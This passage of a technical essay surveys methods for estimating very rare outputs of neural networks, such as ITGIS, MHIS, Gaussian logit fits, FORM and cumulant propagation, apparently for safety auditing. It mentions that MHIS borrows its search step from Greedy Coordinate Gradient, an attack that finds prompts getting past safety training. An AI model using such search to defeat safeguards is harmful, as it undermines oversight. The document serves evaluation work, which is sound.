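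Suppose a position has two possible tokens, "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, and their scores are 0 and 2. At T = 1, the unnormalised values are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, which normalise to probabilities of 0.55 for "a" and 0.45 for "b". The position then contributes a factor of 0.9/0.55 = 1.64 to the input's weight if the token is "a", and 0.1/0.45 = 0.22 if it is "b". An input's weight is the product of these factors over all positions.

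There is a circularity here, since the scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores. ITGIS gets around this by improving both in turns:

1. Start with all scores at zero, so that q = p.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from the current q, and run the model forwards and backwards on each to get its output and gradient.
3. Compute an importance sampling estimate from this batch, using the weights for the q that produced it.
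4. Average the gradients over the batch, and blend them into the scores with a moving average in which each older batch counts 0.9 times as much as the next.
5. Recompute q from the new scores and go back to step 2.

The moving average reduces noise in the scores and halves the influence of old batches about every seven rounds. The final estimate is the plain average of all the batch estimates. Each q is fixed before its batch is drawn, so every batch estimate is unbiased, including the early ones. However, the early batches will usually contain no hits. If the first 10 of 256 batches contribute nothing, the final estimate will be about 4% too low, which is small compared with the other errors.

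### Two tokens that must match

ITGIS cannot account for interactions between tokens. ARC gives the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose each of these tokens is drawn uniformly from 1,000 values and the model produces the target exactly when they match, so P = 10⁻³.

The ideal proposal picks one of the 1,000 matching pairs at random. For a product proposal q₁ × q₂, the divergence from this ideal is

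L = −ln 1,000 − (average of ln q₁(v)) − (average of ln q₂(v)),

with the averages taken over the 1,000 values. The average logarithm of a set of probabilities is highest when they are all equal, so the best product proposal is uniform in both positions. That is the original distribution, and it gives L = ln 1,000. No choice of scores can therefore improve on naive sampling. The same holds if three separate pairs of tokens all have to match, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹.

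The gradients don't help ITGIS either. If the target logit is c when the tokens match and 0 otherwise, the score of token v at one position is c times the probability of v at the other. At the start, this score is the same for every v, so the proposal changes only through sampling noise. With a small vocabulary and a low temperature, the noise can grow, because making v more likely at one position raises its score at the other. The proposal may then settle on a single token, in which case nearly all the matches it produces are of that token and the estimate misses most of the others.

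A milder version of the problem arises when two unrelated patterns both trigger the target. Suppose each pattern fixes the same ten positions, and the two patterns have different tokens at every one. A mixture could produce each pattern half the time, but a product proposal that gives each of the two tokens probability 1/2 at every position produces a complete pattern only once in 512 draws on average and otherwise mixes pieces of both.

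### MHIS: a random walk over inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the entire input by its target logit, instead of adding up scores for the separate tokens:

q(x) = p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(M_t(x)/T)].

In the matching example, with c/T = 7, this multiplies the probability of every matching pair by e⁷ ≈ 1,100 before normalisation. Z is then about 2.1, and 52% of draws from q are matches, all equally likely, as they should be.

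However, this q is hard to sample from. It does not factor into separate distributions for each position, and Z is a sum over every possible input. MHIS uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through input space and in the long run visits each input in proportion to q(x), without needing to know Z. Each step starts from the current input x and changes at most one token:

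1. Pick a position i at random, and compute the gradient g of the target logit with respect to the token there.
2. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to p_i(v)·exp(g_v/T), which gives a candidate input x′.
3. Run the model on x′ and compute the acceptance ratio r.
4. Move to x′ with probability min(1, r), and otherwise stay at x and count it again.

Writing φ(x′|x) for the probability of suggesting x′ from x, the acceptance ratio is

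r = [q(x′)·φ(x|x′)] / [q(x)·φ(x′|x)].

Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels. The token probabilities p_i cancel as well once φ is written out, leaving

r = exp[(M_t(x′) − M_t(x))/T] × exp[(g′_u − g_v)/T] × S(x)/S(x′),

where u is the old token at position i, g′ is the gradient at x′, and S(x) is the sum of p_i(v)·exp(g_v/T) over all tokens v. If the gradient predicts a large rise in the logit that does not happen, r tends to be small and the walk usually stays put. In this way, a gradient that is only approximately right can guide the search without distorting the distribution that the walk converges to.

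Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses gradients to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. They note that any method of searching for bad inputs can be used as an importance sampler if its importance weights can be computed.

In the matching example, the gradient is exact. When the walk picks the first position, it has a 52% probability of proposing the token that matches the second, and r is always 1. A walk starting from an ordinary input therefore reaches a match within a few steps. In a real model, the walk takes longer to reach typical inputs of q, so MHIS discards the first steps, called the burn-in. Successive inputs also differ by at most one token, so 1,000 recorded steps carry less information than 1,000 independent draws.

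### The weights in MHIS

Dividing p by q gives the importance weight:

p(x)/q(x) = Z·exp(−M_t(x)/T).

Inputs with a higher target logit get less weight because q samples them more often. In the matching example, each match has a weight of 2.1/1,100 = 0.0019. Since 52% of draws are matches, the estimate is 0.001, which is the correct value.

The last line of the MHIS pseudocode, Algorithm 2 in both Wu and Hilton's paper and Wu's thesis, weights each hit by exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z, which is q/p instead of p/q. In the example, this would give a probability estimate of about 270. The general formula in both texts has p/q, so the line is most likely a misprint and not an error in the method, but anyone implementing MHIS from the pseudocode will need to correct it.

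The weight still contains Z, which MHIS estimates from the walk itself. Under q, the average of exp(−M_t/T) is

Σ [p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z]·exp(−M_t(x)/T) = 1/Z,

so Z is one over that average. Substituting this into the estimate gives a simpler form:

estimate = (sum of exp(−M_t/T) over the hits) / (sum of exp(−M_t/T) over all recorded inputs).

This estimate is a weighted fraction of hits, so it is 0 if none of the recorded inputs is a hit and 1 if all of them are, however small the true probability. The walk therefore has to visit some fairly ordinary inputs as well as triggering ones. Estimating Z adds some error even with independent draws from q. In the matching example, 1,000 such draws would give a relative error of about 3% if Z were known and about 6% if it had to be estimated from the same draws. Wu reports that the method of estimating Z made little practical difference, because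 most of the error came from other steps.

### A score that rises towards the event

MHIS can estimate very small probabilities if the target logit rises in stages. Suppose that three pairs of tokens must match, that P is 10⁻⁹, and that each matching pair adds c to the target logit. With c/T = 7 as before, each pair matches about half the time under q, and all three match in 14% of draws. A thousand independent draws would give a relative error of about 13%. Naive sampling would need around 60 billion runs to achieve the same error.

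Now suppose the logit goes up only when all three pairs match. The probability is still 10⁻⁹, but the gradient is zero unless two of the pairs already match. Until then, the walk replaces tokens at random. In 65,536 steps, it has about a 7% chance of finding a triggering input, even when T is low enough that q puts most of its probability on such inputs.

Separate regions are a problem here too, because the walk changes only one token at a time. To get from one ten-token pattern to another, it has to pass through inputs that contain only part of each. If these inputs have low target logits, the walk may never reach the second pattern and will sample only the first. Running several walks from different starting points helps, but doesn't guarantee that they will find every pattern or sample the patterns in the right proportions.

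Using the target logit as the score creates a subtler mismatch, because the prediction depends on the margin between the target logit and the other logits. A change to the input that raises every logit by the same amount increases the score but leaves the prediction unchanged. The importance weights correct for this on average, but the walk wastes steps on inputs that are no closer to triggering the behaviour.

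### Choosing the temperature

Both methods depend on the temperature T. When T is very high, the scores have little effect on q, so q is nearly the same as p and both methods reduce to naive sampling. If T is too low, q concentrates on the few inputs with the highest scores and rarely produces triggers with lower scores, which may account for most of the probability.

ITGIS can need more draws at low temperatures because it can distort the token distribution at positions that don't affect the event. In the two-token example, moving a position from 90/10 to 55/45 adds 0.29 to L if its token doesn't affect the event. With 30 such positions, L rises by 8.8 and the method needs nearly 7,000 times as many draws. Small scores caused only by gradient noise can add up in the same way.

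Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature on more common target tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. An auditor could do the same, but this assumes that a temperature that works for these tokens also works for rarer ones.

The normal distribution gives some idea of how much accuracy that assumption loses. Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(x/T) and renormalising gives N(1/T, 1), so the proposal N(5, 1) corresponds to a score of x and T = 0.2. Tuning the shift on the event Z > 3.7, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴, gives the proposal N(3.7, 1). If the same proposal is then used for Z > 5.6, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁸, 1,000 draws give a relative error of 23%, compared with 8% for a proposal centred at 5.6. Reaching the same accuracy takes about eight times as many draws, which is tolerable. But this is an easy case, because the event occupies only one region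 and the score increases towards it. In a language model, the inputs that trigger the rare token may look nothing like those that trigger common ones, in which case tuning on common tokens gives little evidence about whether the search will find them.

### What the methods require of the inputs

ITGIS needs the probability of each token at each position, and its product form requires the positions to be independent. MHIS is more flexible in principle because its acceptance ratio only compares the probabilities of two inputs. On the benchmark, that comparison involves a single token. If another language model generated the inputs, changing one token would change the probabilities of all later tokens, and each step would also require running that model. Wu and Hilton suggest adapting their methods to such distributions but did not try it. They also did not try more advanced samplers, such as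 twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers text towards a goal while generating it. ARC says these samplers might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS.

It is also unclear how well the random walk works on larger models. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues built a variant of MHIS that uses a fast gradient-based test to discard poor candidates before running the full model. On the 1-layer model, it cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, the estimates from both the original and the variant were far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too low because the walk rarely reaches a triggering input when probabilities are around 10⁻⁹ and it uses 2¹⁶ model calls.

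## Gaussian and linear models of the output

When a search finds no triggering input, importance sampling returns zero. A model fitted to the margins of ordinary inputs can still return a positive estimate, because inputs that do not trigger the behaviour also have margins, some closer to zero than others. The simplest such model is a normal distribution.

### Gaussian Logit Difference

Wu and Hilton include Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) as a deliberately simple baseline. Run the model on a set of ordinary inputs, record the margin for each, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and report the part of the fitted normal distribution that lies above zero:

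Pr[N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0] = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a rare token μ is negative, so the estimate depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies below zero. (Wu and Hilton include the target itself in the maximum they subtract, so their difference is never positive. For a token that the samples never produce, the two definitions agree.)

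With μ = −8 and σ = 1.5, zero is 5.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is 4.8 × 10⁻⁸. If the margin is normal, 65,536 samples give this estimate a relative error of about 8%. Naive sampling would need around 3 billion samples to reach the same error.

But the estimate is very sensitive to σ. Raising σ by 10%, to 1.65, multiplies the estimate by 13, to 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, and lowering σ by 10% divides it by 31, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. For small changes, the percentage change in the estimate is roughly (μ/σ)² + 1 times the percentage change in σ, or 29 times in this example. With 1,000 samples, the typical error in σ is 2.2%, enough to change the estimate by a factor of about two, even though Wu and Hilton correctly remark that far fewer than 65,536 samples are needed to estimate μ and σ themselves accurately.

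The assumption of normality is a larger worry. By Cantelli's inequality, a variable with this mean and standard deviation exceeds zero with probability at most 1/(1 + 5.33²), or 3.4%, and some distributions reach that limit. So μ and σ alone are compatible with any probability from 0 to 3.4%, and only the assumption of normality narrows that range to a single estimate.

### The fitted version

On the benchmark, Wu and Hilton replace the normal tail with

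exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and choose a, b, c and ε to minimise the loss over all the target tokens of a given distribution. They use this form because it follows the normal density, which is close to the tail probability, up to a slowly changing factor, when the tail is small. With a = 1/√2, b = −2.6 and the other two constants at zero, it stays within 20% of the exact normal tail for all probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

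This is nearly the same correction as the one applied to the other methods. If x = exp(−μ²/(2σ²)) and ε = 0, the expression becomes e^b·x^(2a²) + c, where c sets a floor. The extra constant ε keeps the ratio from becoming huge for tokens whose margin hardly varies.

All tokens in a distribution share the same fitted constants, so when ε is zero, the fit cannot change how μ/σ ranks them. A token with μ/σ = −5 always gets a higher estimate than one with μ/σ = −6. GLD's benchmark score therefore mostly measures whether μ/σ tracks how rare a token is, and GLD barely beat the optimal constant estimate.

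### Why ordinary samples reveal little about the tail

Part of the problem is that the margin includes a maximum over 48,261 other logits. This maximum would not be normally distributed even if every logit were.

Suppose first that all 48,262 logits are independent standard normals. By symmetry, the model predicts each token with probability 1/48,262, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The largest of the other logits has mean 4.22 and standard deviation 0.28, so the margin has mean −4.22 and standard deviation 1.04. GLD gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is close because when the target has the largest logit, the reason is usually that its own logit is unusually high, and that logit is normal.

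If the target logit is now fixed at 3.37 on every input, the model predicts the target only when all 48,261 other logits are below 3.37, which has probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The margin has mean −0.85 and standard deviation 0.28, so GLD gives 1.2 × 10⁻³, about 95,000 times too high. GLD overestimates because the largest of many normal variables is sometimes much higher than usual but hardly ever much lower, and here the model predicts the target only when it is much lower. Counting hits in 65,536 runs would reveal the error, since GLD's estimate implies about 80 and there would almost certainly be none.

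Real logits are correlated, and both cases are extremes, but a mean and a standard deviation are not enough to determine which case a given token resembles.

The inputs can also come in clusters. In the benchmark's caps distribution, a token that suits "He screamed" may have a very different margin after "She screamed". In icl, each prompt pairs letters with words ("A for American") and ends with a randomly chosen letter whose word the model must predict, so a word's margin probably depends heavily on that letter.

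The margin may be approximately normal near its centre, because many tokens contribute to it and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses a central limit theorem to extend a Gaussian formula for classifiers to other kinds of noise. But the approximation becomes accurate near the centre before it does in the tails. The theorem makes only the absolute error small, and that error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event.

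If an input has 30 independent tokens, each with a 10% chance of adding 1 to a margin that starts at −12.5, the margin has mean −9.5 and standard deviation 1.64.

| Event | Exact probability | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 tokens contribute | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| At least 13 contribute (positive margin) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The approximation is about 600 times too low in the tail, although it would look accurate in a histogram of the bulk. The count is skewed towards high values, and μ and σ do not measure skewness. Higher cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution, can measure it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks these cumulants through a network's inner layers.

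### A rare cluster that causes every failure

Suppose almost all inputs have margins drawn from N(−8, 1), and a small cluster has margins drawn from another normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Given the mixture's exact mean and standard deviation, unfitted GLD gives the following.

| Share of inputs in the small cluster | Its mean margin | True probability | GLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
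| 1 in 10,000 | −3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | −3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 in 100 | −30 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the second row, almost all failures come from the small cluster, which barely shifts μ or σ, so the GLD estimate is 200 million times too low. In the last row, the small cluster never triggers the behaviour, but its distance from the rest inflates σ, so the GLD estimate is 500 billion times too high.

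Some of this is avoidable. In the third row, about 655 of the 65,536 samples come from the small cluster. Anyone who can identify them can fit a separate normal distribution to them, multiply its tail by 1/100 and get almost the right answer. The second row has only six or seven such samples, which would stand out in a histogram but would give a poor fit. If the cluster's share were one in a million, there would be a 94% chance of drawing no samples from it, and then no model fitted to the margins could detect it.

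### Gaussian inputs and a linear margin

There is one setting in which unfitted GLD is exact. Let the input x be a vector drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and let the margin be a linear function g(x) = w·x + b. A linear function of a normal vector is normal, so the margin has mean w·m + b and variance wᵀΣw, and

Pr[g(x) > 0] = Φ(−β), with β = −(w·m + b)/√(wᵀΣw).

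β is also the distance from the mean input to the nearest input with zero margin, measured after whitening. Whitening is a change of coordinates that puts the mean at the origin and makes the inputs uncorrelated with variance one, so the normal distribution looks the same in every direction. The inputs with zero margin form a flat boundary. If we rotate the axes until the first one points straight at this boundary, the event is "the first coordinate exceeds β".

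For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 2, and let g = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 25. In the whitened coordinates u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₂/2, this becomes g = 3u₁ + 4u₂ − 25. The point on the boundary g = 0 nearest the origin is (3, 4), at distance 5, so the probability that g ≥ 0 is Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. In the original coordinates that point is (3, 8), and it has the highest probability density of any input with g ≥ 0.

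### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers developed the same ratio as GLD, with the opposite sign, for loads and strengths. According to *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012), Cornell's 1969 reliability index is the mean of the safety margin divided by its standard deviation. The sign differs because engineers count a positive margin as safe.

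The index depends on how the margin is written, even when the failure region stays the same. Der Kiureghian's *Structural and System Reliability* calls this flaw a lack of invariance. In UBC's *Slides on FOSM and FORM* (2024), a structure has a resistance R of 30 ± 5 and a load S of 20 ± 10, with a correlation of 0.5, and fails when S exceeds R. Writing the margin as R − S gives an index of 1.15, but writing it as ln R − ln S gives 0.92. In a worked example by Song, from a course at Seoul National University, two equivalent margins give failure probabilities of 3.5% and 0.44%.

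GLD has the same flaw, which can be much worse for rare events. Cubing every margin preserves its sign, so the model's predictions stay the same. But if the original margin is normal with μ = −8 and σ = 1.5, the cubed margin has mean −566 and standard deviation 308, and GLD's estimate rises from 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.3%. Cubing is an artificial example, but margins are not guaranteed to be normal on the logit scale either.

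Hasofer and Lind removed the flaw in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974), by defining the index as the distance from the mean to the nearest failure point in whitened coordinates. That distance depends only on the failure region. The first-order reliability method (FORM) grew out of this definition. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) gives the derivation in its modern form, which has four steps:

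1. Transform the uncertain inputs into independent standard normals u.
2. Find the failure point u* nearest to the origin, called the design point. Since the density falls with distance from the origin, it is also the most likely failure point.
3. Replace the boundary with a flat one that touches it at u*.
4. Report Φ(−β), where β is the length of u*.

The usual search for u* linearises g at the current point u, then jumps to the point of the linearised boundary that is closest to the origin:

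u_new = [(∇g·u − g(u))/‖∇g‖²]·∇g.

In the linear example, one iteration from the origin reaches (3, 4). Curved boundaries take a few more. In one test problem from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), MATLAB code written by ChatGPT took six iterations to reach β = 2.74, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.3%.

Engineers still use FORM. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies it to a slope whose soil strength varies from place to place. Three approximations of the slope's stability gave FORM estimates of 10.9%, 10.7% and 13.0%, all inside the interval from direct simulation. Probabilities this large are easy to check by simulation, but the agreement is little evidence of how well FORM would do at 10⁻⁸. Der Kiureghian (2024) states in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*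 that FORM provides no measure of its own error.

The search can also stop at the wrong point. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) explains that the search relies on the margin leading steadily towards the most central failure point. If it stops at a more distant one, β is too large and the estimated probability is too low, much as when an importance sampler misses a failure region.

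### Neural networks under Gaussian noise

The method suits image classifiers better than language models, because researchers can add Gaussian noise to an image, which makes the inputs exactly normal. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the formula in reverse to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate. If a linear classifier misclassifies a fraction p of noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation s in each pixel value, the nearest error is at distance −sΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. With p = 1% and s = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values is at distance 5.5, more than twenty times as far away.

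They then compared this prediction with the nearest errors that an attack could find on real networks, at noise levels that caused a 1% error rate. Most test images came close to the linear prediction, but individual images could deviate. For one ImageNet picture, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

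That is only 23% off, which is accurate enough to explain why adversarial examples exist but less adequate for estimating the probability. Converting 0.189 back to a probability gives 0.9%, nine times the measured rate. If the true probability were 10⁻⁸, a β that is 23% too small would give an estimate about 800 times too high.

Han and colleagues directly estimate the probability that a classifier keeps its prediction under noise. For a linear classifier with two classes, this probability is a single Φ. With more classes, the noise can cross several boundaries at once, so adding up the separate probabilities would count some noisy copies more than once. The exact probability is a multivariate normal probability that accounts for the angles between all the boundaries. It has no simple formula in general, so they approximate it by sampling in a space with one dimension per rival class, which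 is efficient when there are far fewer classes than pixels. The language models in the benchmark instead have far more classes than inputs to the linear layer, with 48,261 rival tokens and 512 numbers in the final activation.

For a real network, they first linearise at the clean image. Their error bound for quadratic boundaries grows with the noise level and with the boundary's curvature relative to its slope. They acknowledge that this linearisation is accurate only near the image, and offer another that holds over larger perturbations. FORM avoids this difficulty by linearising at the failure point, but that point must first be found.

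Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, combine the two approaches. They use adversarial attacks to guide an importance sampler, and compare it with FORM on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR10. They acknowledge that their method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet's. The linear model is also useful as a test case with a known answer. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, set its threshold to make the true probability exactly 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹², then measure the errors of four sampling methods against that value.

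### An upper bound for convex regions

If the failure region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, its probability under a standard normal distribution is at most Φ(−β). The whole region lies on the far side of the flat boundary that passes through the nearest point u* at right angles to the line from the origin. If a failure point lay on the origin's side, the line from u* to that point would stay inside the region by convexity and would start by moving closer to the origin, so u* would not be the nearest point. The far side has probability Φ(−β), so the region's probability cannot be higher.

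Under argmax prediction, the target's logit has to exceed each of the other 48,261 logits. Each comparison is linear in the final activation, so the set of activations that satisfy them all (the acceptance region) is convex. If final activations were normally distributed, the distance to the nearest activation in this region would therefore give an upper bound on the token's probability.

The opposite event is that a linear classifier changes its prediction, and crossing any one boundary is enough for that. The region therefore contains everything beyond the nearest boundary, so Φ(−β) is a lower bound on the probability. For example, when the event is |Z| > 5, Φ(−β) is half the true probability.

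The upper bound can be very loose when many constraints meet near the nearest point. Suppose the behaviour requires k independent standard normal variables to all exceed the same threshold a ≥ 0. The nearest failure point then has every coordinate equal to a, so β = a√k.

| Constraints (k) | Threshold (a) | True probability | β | Φ(−β) | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.61 | 10⁻⁸ | 5.61 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
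| 2 | 3.72 | 10⁻⁸ | 5.26 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 10⁻⁸ | 4.65 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 160 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻⁸ | 3.62 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 14,000 |
| 27 | 0 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0.5 | 67 million |

In the last row, each constraint holds with probability 1/2, and the mean lies on the edge of the region. The event is rare because all 27 constraints must hold together, which the distance does not measure. The 48,262 independent logits from earlier are a similar case. All the logits are tied at the mean, so β is zero and the bound is 1/2, although the true probability is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. GLD was nearly right there because it samples the maximum, which accounts for all the competing logits at once.

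Der Kiureghian describes FORM as exact in the limit of large β. In one sense, this holds for any closed failure region that excludes the origin. A lemma in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) shows that as Gaussian noise of standard deviation s shrinks, −s² times the logarithm of the region's probability tends to half the squared distance to its nearest point. But FORM can get the logarithm nearly right while its probability estimate is off by a large factor. With two constraints, its overestimate grows from a factor of 7 at a probability of 10⁻⁸ to about 17 at 10⁻⁴⁰.

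Der Kiureghian also warns that the region around the design point stops dominating the probability as the number of dimensions grows, because much more volume lies farther out. He adds that the boundary in structural problems tends to be flat in most directions, which reduces this effect. Whether acceptance regions in language models are similarly flat depends on how many rival tokens are nearly tied with the target at the nearest point, and on the angles between their boundaries.

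The bound also depends on the distribution being normal. In the mixture where one input in 10,000 has a mean margin of −3, the failure region is simply every margin above zero, yet the true probability is 200 million times Φ(−β). Noise added to an image is normal by construction, but a deep network can turn a flat boundary between its logits into a curved one between images, so the failure region may no longer be convex. At the final activation of a language model the region is convex, but the activations are computed from discrete tokens through several nonlinear layers, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be normal far from their mean. Wu and Hilton therefore use the nearest accepting activation only to choose a direction for QLD, and estimate the distribution along that direction from samples.

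## Carrying a distribution through the layers

GLD still has to run the model on many inputs. Another option is to start from a distribution over the inputs and calculate from the weights how each layer changes it, without running the model on any particular input. If the calculation is accurate enough, it gives a positive probability for an event too rare to appear in any practical number of runs.

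Wu calls such methods deduction-projection estimators because they alternate between two operations. Deduction computes the exact distribution that a layer produces from the current one. The result is usually too complicated to store, so projection replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family. All of the error in the final answer therefore comes from what the projections discard.

### Covariance propagation

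The most common family is the multivariate normal distributions. The normal distribution closest to any other distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence is the one with the same mean and covariance matrix. Covariance propagation therefore carries only a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ from each layer to the next.

Take a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying an activation function to each number separately. The usual activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Multiplying by a matrix W turns μ into Wμ and Σ into WΣWᵀ, with no error. For a ReLU unit whose input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has

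mean μΦ(α) + σφ(α) and mean square (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α),

where α = μ/σ and φ is the standard normal density. With a standard normal input, α = 0, Φ(α) = 0.5 and φ(α) = 0.399. The output then has mean 0.399, mean square 0.5 and variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

The mean and variance are exact, but replacing the true distribution with N(0.399, 0.341) introduces error. This normal distribution puts 25% of its probability below zero, whereas the real output is never negative and is exactly zero half the time. The error often matters little, because the next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many weakly related terms is close to normal.

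The covariance between two ReLU outputs is harder to calculate because it involves the two-dimensional normal distribution function, which has no closed form. Wu suggests either numerical integration or applying the ReLUs one coordinate at a time, with a projection after each. The second method has exact formulas but requires many more projections, and Wu expects numerical integration to be more accurate.

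Wu gives the network ReLU(x − 10), with x standard normal, as an example of a case that suits calculation. No realistic number of samples could distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. The input to the ReLU is N(−10, 1), so the output exceeds 1 with probability Φ(−11), or 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸. But we have to calculate this probability before fitting a normal distribution to the ReLU's output. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance has a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so an output of 1 is more than two trillion standard deviations from the mean, and the estimated probability of exceeding it is far too small.

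The Alignment Research Center sketched another family of distributions, in which each layer's activations are a sum of independent features, each with its own distribution of strengths. The features would be chosen by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may also neglect the tail. A "lethality" feature could help a lot in predicting catastrophic outputs but hardly at all in predicting typical ones, so leaving it out would barely raise the divergence. The Center calls finding a better objective one of the major open questions for this approach.

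### Cumulants as corrections to the normal distribution

Cumulants extend means and covariances to higher orders. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. For a single variable, the third cumulant is E[(X − μ)³], which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The general definition is recursive: the average of a product is the sum, over all ways of splitting its factors into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants. For two variables this gives

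E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Setting it to zero gives back the presumption of independence.

Since the higher cumulants of a normal distribution are all zero, nonzero ones can partly correct the errors that a normal fit makes in the tail. Let Z have mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant γ. The leading correction to the normal tail is

Pr[Z > t] ≈ Φ(−t) + (γ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t).

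Take the sum of 400 independent exponential variables, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Its third cumulant is only 0.1.

| Threshold t | True probability | Normal tail | With the third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 8.6 × 10⁻¹² |

The third-order correction removes nearly all of the error at t = 3, but it becomes unreliable further into the tail. At t = 7, the normal approximation's tail probability is 93 times too low, and the corrected one is still 14 times too low. If we flip the variable's sign, so that γ = −0.1, the formula gives a negative probability at t = 5, −3.1 × 10⁻⁷, when the true value is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.

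Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, carries the cumulants up to some maximum order K through the network. Matrix multiplication is again exact, because each new cumulant is a weighted sum of old ones of the same order. For the activation functions, Wu and colleagues use Hermite expansions. A Hermite expansion writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a chosen normal distribution, in this case the one with the neuron's own mean and variance. For ReLU and a standard normal input, it begins

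ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The constant term is the mean output. If the inputs of two units have correlation ρ, the linear terms contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × ρ to the covariance of the outputs, and the quadratic terms contribute about 0.08ρ². In a wide network with random weights, correlations between different neurons are typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. For n = 256 this is 1/16, and the linear term alone then underestimates the covariance by only 2%.

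But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ = 1. The linear term then gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues avoid it by also expanding powers of the activation function, which gives the variances (and other cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once) without that truncation error. For odd K, they also track one overall total from order K + 1. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

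### Wide networks with random weights

Their May 2026 results are for MLPs with independent normal weights of variance 2/n and independent standard normal inputs. The method uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over all inputs. They average over many random networks only to score the estimates.

Wu and colleagues proved that in these networks, with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. ReLU is not a polynomial, but in tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers, the errors closely followed the same curve at large widths. At small widths, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse.

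A higher K also takes more computation. The third-order cumulants of 256 neurons form a table of 17 million numbers (though many are duplicates), and in general the basic method takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹, which only matches naive sampling at the same accuracy. A factorised version improves on this by storing the highest-order table in a compressed form, which saves a factor of n when K is at least 3. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², it takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

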